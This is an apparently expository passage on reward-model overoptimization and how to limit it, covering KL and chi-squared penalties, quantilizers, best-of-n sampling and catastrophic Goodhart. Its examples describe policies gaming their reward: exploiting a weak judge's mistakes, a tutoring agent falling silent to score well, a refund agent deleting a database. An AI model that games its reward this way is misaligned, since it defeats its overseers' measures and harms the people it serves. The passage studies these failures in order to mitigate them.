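Attainability is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the reward has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one. The second factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety threshold and roughly the value an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary reward.

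If the threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an arbitrary reward gives about 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest that far more might be needed, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For the second factor to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare we think safe outcomes are.

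The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but reward models are meant to generalize. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The paper argues that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This argument is weaker for some groups. For example, an agent can almost always leave things as they are. If all the outcomes in which it does so have roughly the same value, they form a group with an attainability close to 1, and the requirement falls to about 4 bits. The theorem then no longer shows that a safe reward is hard to specify, though it may still be.

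A third theorem shows that even a reward with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it only to a limited degree. It guarantees that a suitable reward and degree of optimization exist, but gives no method for finding them.

An optimizer can be unsafe even when its reward model scores actions instead of outcomes. In the 1,000-answer example, the reward model scores the policy's action directly, and the optimizer still gets −100. The imitator is safer because it is trained to match the demonstrator's frequencies, and a policy that always gives the same answer doesn't match them. The disadvantage of imitation is that it needs demonstrations. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but can't record a demonstration.

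### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score from the reward model rises while its true performance falls. Measuring it directly would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimized a policy against the proxy score and tracked its gold score. The policy had first been trained to copy human demonstrations, so each gold-score curve starts with an imitating policy.

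The gold score first rose above the imitator's and then fell. With best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the change in gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

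Normally distributed scoring errors, independent of the true value, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme case from an overoptimized model. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, the model repeated phrases about ensuring transparency and integrity. The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

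Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score, but the gain from data can be slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best gain a policy could reach, stopping at the peak, grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain is at most

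σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. For the smallest proxy, the data hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The theory assumes that comparisons say nothing about answers outside them, and that such an answer is average in expectation. It can therefore explain why gains level off, but not how much harm an optimizer might do.

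More recent experiments use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks for each answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, and every 20 steps they graded answers to separate test questions with both that judge and a stronger one. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. The pattern was the same for smaller models and steeper for science:

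| Model size and subject | Peak score from the stronger judge | Its average over steps 400–600 | Training reward over the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| 4B, medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 96.9% |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 97.2% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 96.2% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 92.7% |

By step 600, the 8B science model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the drop to 16.4 points. The training reward comes from different questions, so the columns aren't directly comparable, and the stronger judge makes mistakes too. But a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount would lower the whole curve and couldn't make the curve rise and then fall.

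A better training judge helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a weak judge reached its best score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With a strong judge, the score kept improving until training ended. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that among the criteria a weak medical judge newly counted as satisfied during training, the share that were actually unsatisfied rose from 39% to 65%, so the model was increasingly rewarded for the judge's mistakes.

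The strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, when other judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. A more accurate judge can't correct for something the rubric leaves out, which is the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites similar declines for methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last.

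A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and others (2025) in which true performance can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the HealthBench result, the policy trained with the weak judge was still better at step 450 than before training. These experiments support the claim that average accuracy doesn't protect an optimizer, but the measured losses are much smaller than the worst case in the 1,000-answer example.

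They would also probably miss rare severe harm. If one answer in 1,000 fell from a typical score of 50% to zero, the average would drop by 0.05 percentage points. The medical test set has 1,000 questions, so such a harm would appear about once per evaluation, and the rubric might not have a criterion for it.

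## Limiting an optimizer by its distance from a demonstrator

We can again bound the harm an optimized policy does if optimization starts from an imitating policy and can move only a limited distance from it. How well this bound protects against rare harm depends on how we measure that distance.

Most training methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy:

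KL = average, over runs by the optimized policy, of log(probability of the run under the optimized policy / its probability under the starting policy)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting policy picks one of 1,000 answers at random, a policy that always gives the same answer is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats away.

### From KL divergence to a bound on harm

1. Take all the runs that the optimized policy makes more likely. Let p be their total probability under the starting policy and q their total probability under the optimized one. Then q − p is the total variation distance.
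2. Sorting runs into two groups discards information, which can't increase the divergence. So KL is at least q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
3. As a function of q, this expression has value and slope zero at q = p, and its second derivative, 1/(q(1 − q)), is never below 4. The function 2(q − p)² has the same value and slope there and a second derivative of exactly 4, so it is never larger.
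4. The total variation distance is therefore at most √(KL/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality.

Putting this into the earlier bound on the gap gives

optimized policy's expected cost ≤ starting policy's expected cost + R × √(KL/2)

Suppose the refund policy is at distance 0.01 from the clerk, so its expected cost is at most 3. Optimizing it while keeping it within 0.0002 nats of where it started adds at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the expected cost is at most 4. If the limit is 2 nats, the added term is 100 and the bound is vacuous.

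Step 2 gives a tighter bound for a particular harm when p and q are the probabilities of that harm. If the starting policy deletes the database in one session in a million, a KL limit of 0.02 nats keeps the optimized policy's rate below about 0.3%, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows 10%. But a limit of 10 nats allows a rate of 76%, and a limit of 13.8 nats allows the policy to delete the database every time. A KL limit completely rules out only harms that the starting policy never causes, because the divergence becomes infinite if the optimized policy gives any probability to an event that had none.

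### Limiting the ratio of probabilities

Limiting how many times more likely any event can become protects much better against rare harm. A quantilizer does this by ranking the starting policy's possible outputs by score and keeping the best ones, up to a total probability of q. It then samples from these in their original proportions. Each output it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so no event's probability can grow by more than that factor.

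Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can return a harmful output only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, so its chance of doing so is at most n times the chance for a single draw. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula can overstate the divergence, though researchers had often treated it as exact. With only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is.

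In the earlier example with one harmful answer among 1,000, suppose that tiny differences in score separate the good answers. If the starting policy matches the demonstrator exactly, the results are:

| Policy | KL in nats | Probability of the harmful answer | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 0.016 | −0.60 |
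| Highest average score within 1.84 nats | 1.84 | 0.36 | −35 |
| Full optimization | 6.91 | 1 | −100 |

Best-of-16 sampling and the KL-limited optimizer have the same KL divergence from the demonstrator, but the optimizer gives the harmful answer more than 20 times as often. KL divergence is an average, so an optimizer can use all the divergence it is allowed on one answer.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she showed that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the policy it starts from. The bound holds for any non-negative costs, however large, so it doesn't include R. If a good answer costs 0 and the harmful one costs 101, the demonstrator's expected cost is 0.101 and the quantilizer's is 1.01, exactly 10 times as much.

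Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score possible for a given guarantee on hidden cost, if we know only the demonstrator's average hidden cost. All of that cost might come from the one output whose probability the optimizer raises by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends on that factor. For a given limit on the factor, an optimizer gets the highest average score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring outputs to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

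The result allows the score to overrate an output but assumes that it never underrates one by much. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if there is no limit on how much better an output can be than its score. A quantilizer might then drop something rare and very valuable that the demonstrator does, such as spotting a fraud ring, because the score doesn't reward it. Without such a limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

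Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by cloning only the recorded runs with the highest scores. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning on the score. In Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, cloning the top 1% of 3,835 runs worked substantially better than cloning all of them. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. A smaller q leaves fewer runs to learn from, so the imitation error can grow.

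The limit must apply to a whole run. If a policy picks the better of two samples at each of 100 decisions, a run can become up to 2^100 times as likely as it would be without the selection. Each selection can also lead to states where the next one does more damage. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent in a certain sense, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

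### When scoring errors have heavy tails

A small KL divergence also doesn't ensure that a higher score means a better policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true utility plus an error. They study heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

Suppose the starting policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, almost always because of scoring errors. An optimized policy produces such outputs with probability 10/t and otherwise acts as before, which raises its average score by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²), which is 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by producing higher-scoring outputs less often.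 With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same increase would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

At t = 1,000,000, the policy acts as before in 99.999% of runs, so its true utility hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to optimization gaining nothing, and the bound on harm still holds. That bound requires a finite R. If true costs were heavy-tailed with no upper limit, expected harm could be arbitrarily large even at a tiny KL divergence.

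Quantilizers can fail to increase true utility for the same reason. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the score's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected outputs' average utility falls back toward the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. The independence is important. If the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores all belong to mediocre answers, even though the noise is unbiased and light-tailed.

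To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, but Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous.

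Kwa and colleagues then searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raised the average score by only about 0.026. A quantilizer that kept the top 1/630,000 of the chat model's answers would have about the same KL divergence and raise the average score far more. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Catastrophic Goodhart also doesn't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true utility.

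### Close to the imitator but not to the demonstrator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which introduced this objection, points out that training usually limits the distance to a learned imitator, not to the demonstrator. KL divergences don't add up like ordinary distances. Suppose the clerk never deletes the database and the imitator deletes it in one session in 1,000. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, but the imitator's divergence from the clerk is infinite, because the imitator does something the clerk never does. Behavior cloning controls the clerk's divergence from the imitator, as in the bound in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), but protecting against new harms would require a bound on the imitator's divergence from the clerk.

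Total variation distances do add up, so a bound relative to the demonstrator survives:

optimized policy's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + R × [√(KL of demonstrator from imitator / 2) + √(KL of optimized policy from imitator / 2)]

This bound is useful only when both divergences are well below 2 nats. Beyond that, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that even ideal imitation may offer little protection. Its imitator averages over all computable models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs:

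1. Take a model that fits the records. Add an exception under which it starts to maximize the learned reward once some event occurs that has never occurred before.
2. If the exception makes the program Δ bits longer, the new model's prior weight is 2^Δ times smaller.
3. Both models predict the existing records equally well, so more records of the same kind don't change this ratio.
4. When the event occurs, an optimizer can switch to maximizing the reward at a total cost of roughly Δ × log 2 nats, or 21 nats for 30 extra bits, no matter how long it then continues.

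More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly. Nobody can run such an imitator, so the result is about a limiting case.

The paper also describes an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a text conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and was also the agent's starting policy. When the agent could diverge from Mixtral by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. With a limit of 10 nats, it did so less consistently.

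A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the starting policy does in one conversation in 22,000. The paper argues that real teachers probably respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence even less often than that, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A language model acting as judge chose the starting policy's conversations over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. Most of the KL divergence came early, when the agent first fell silent, so the paper advises engineers to watch the total over a run instead of the average per token.

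The proposed remedy is to limit the policy's distance from Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 5 nats of the imitator is then also within 5 nats of the demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Like the imitator, the policy must sometimes ask for help. The paper leaves open how to approximate the method for a large model.

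### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence is the average, over runs by the optimized policy, of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, minus 1. It averages the ratio itself where KL averages the ratio's logarithm, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily. The next table takes four measures and sets each limit at the value that a 0.1-quantilizer has. It shows how likely a harm could become if the starting policy causes it in one run in a million:

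| Measure | Limit | Highest probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.003 |
| Largest ratio of probabilities | 10 | 0.00001 |

Penalties behave similarly. Suppose scores range from 0 to S. Training that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score and can reach e^(S/β). If the penalty is instead β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the factor grows linearly with the score above some threshold and never exceeds 1 + S/β. For S/β = 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

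Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a chi-squared penalty to choose among sampled answers. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws answers from the starting policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. They prove that drawing more samples doesn't make the results worse beyond a point set by the penalty, whereas with best-of-n sampling it eventually does. In a test on grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, but the new method's accuracy did not fall.

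### Limiting the states a policy reaches

In long tasks, small changes to individual actions can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a policy that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients and whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time keeps the policy's actions close to the starting policy's but takes the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the difference in occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

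They compared the methods in five tasks. Higher true rewards are better, and the figures are medians of five training runs:

| Task | Starting policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
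| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a limit, optimization made every policy worse than its starting point. The occupancy penalty helped most with insulin. When a language model gives a single answer, limiting its actions is the same as limiting its occupancy, so the last row compares only KL with chi-squared. The difference between those two is small.

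These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. Occupancy is also impossible to compute exactly in large tasks, so they train a second network to estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancies, and the limit is only as reliable as that network.

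### Choosing a limit

Any limit also restricts improvements. Best-of-16 sampling can make an excellent answer that the starting policy gives one time in a million at most 16 times as likely. Some of this loss is unavoidable when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some better policy from the starting policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a reward shortfall relative to that better policy of less than ¼ × √(C × ε²). For ε = 0.1 and C = 100, this bound is 0.25.

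Two guarantees can help to choose q for a quantilizer. If the demonstrator's average hidden cost is k and the score never underrates an output, the true gain over the demonstrator is at least

score gain − k × (1/q − 1)

The other guarantee comes from Laidlaw and colleagues and uses the correlation r between score and true reward on the starting policy's outputs. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward,

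true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

For a quantilizer, the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. The table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1:

| Fraction kept (q) | Score gain | Guaranteed gain if k = 0.1 | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
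| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −7.2 | −1.9 |

Of the values in the table, q = 0.2 has the best guarantee under both rules. If the score were perfectly accurate, choosing 0.2 instead of 0.01 would reduce the improvement by 1.27 standard deviations.

Both rules need a correlation that is hard to estimate when harm is rare. Suppose the 999 good answers vary in value with a standard deviation of 1 and their scores equal their values. The one harmful answer lowers the true correlation to about 0.27. A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing that answer, and the measured correlation would then be 1.

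For severe harm, it is safer to calculate the largest allowable n or 1/q by dividing the highest acceptable probability of the harm by an upper limit on the imitator's probability of causing it. Better imitation lowers that limit, which leaves more room for optimization. Under the Hellinger bound, the refund policy could delete the database in at most 0.000121 of its sessions. If the company can simulate whole sessions and carry out the best of 16, the limit rises to about 0.0019, or 190 deletions a year in 100,000 sessions. With the imitator that hands uncertain decisions to the clerk, the limit would be about four deletions a year, ignoring the small chance that the imitator discards the true model.
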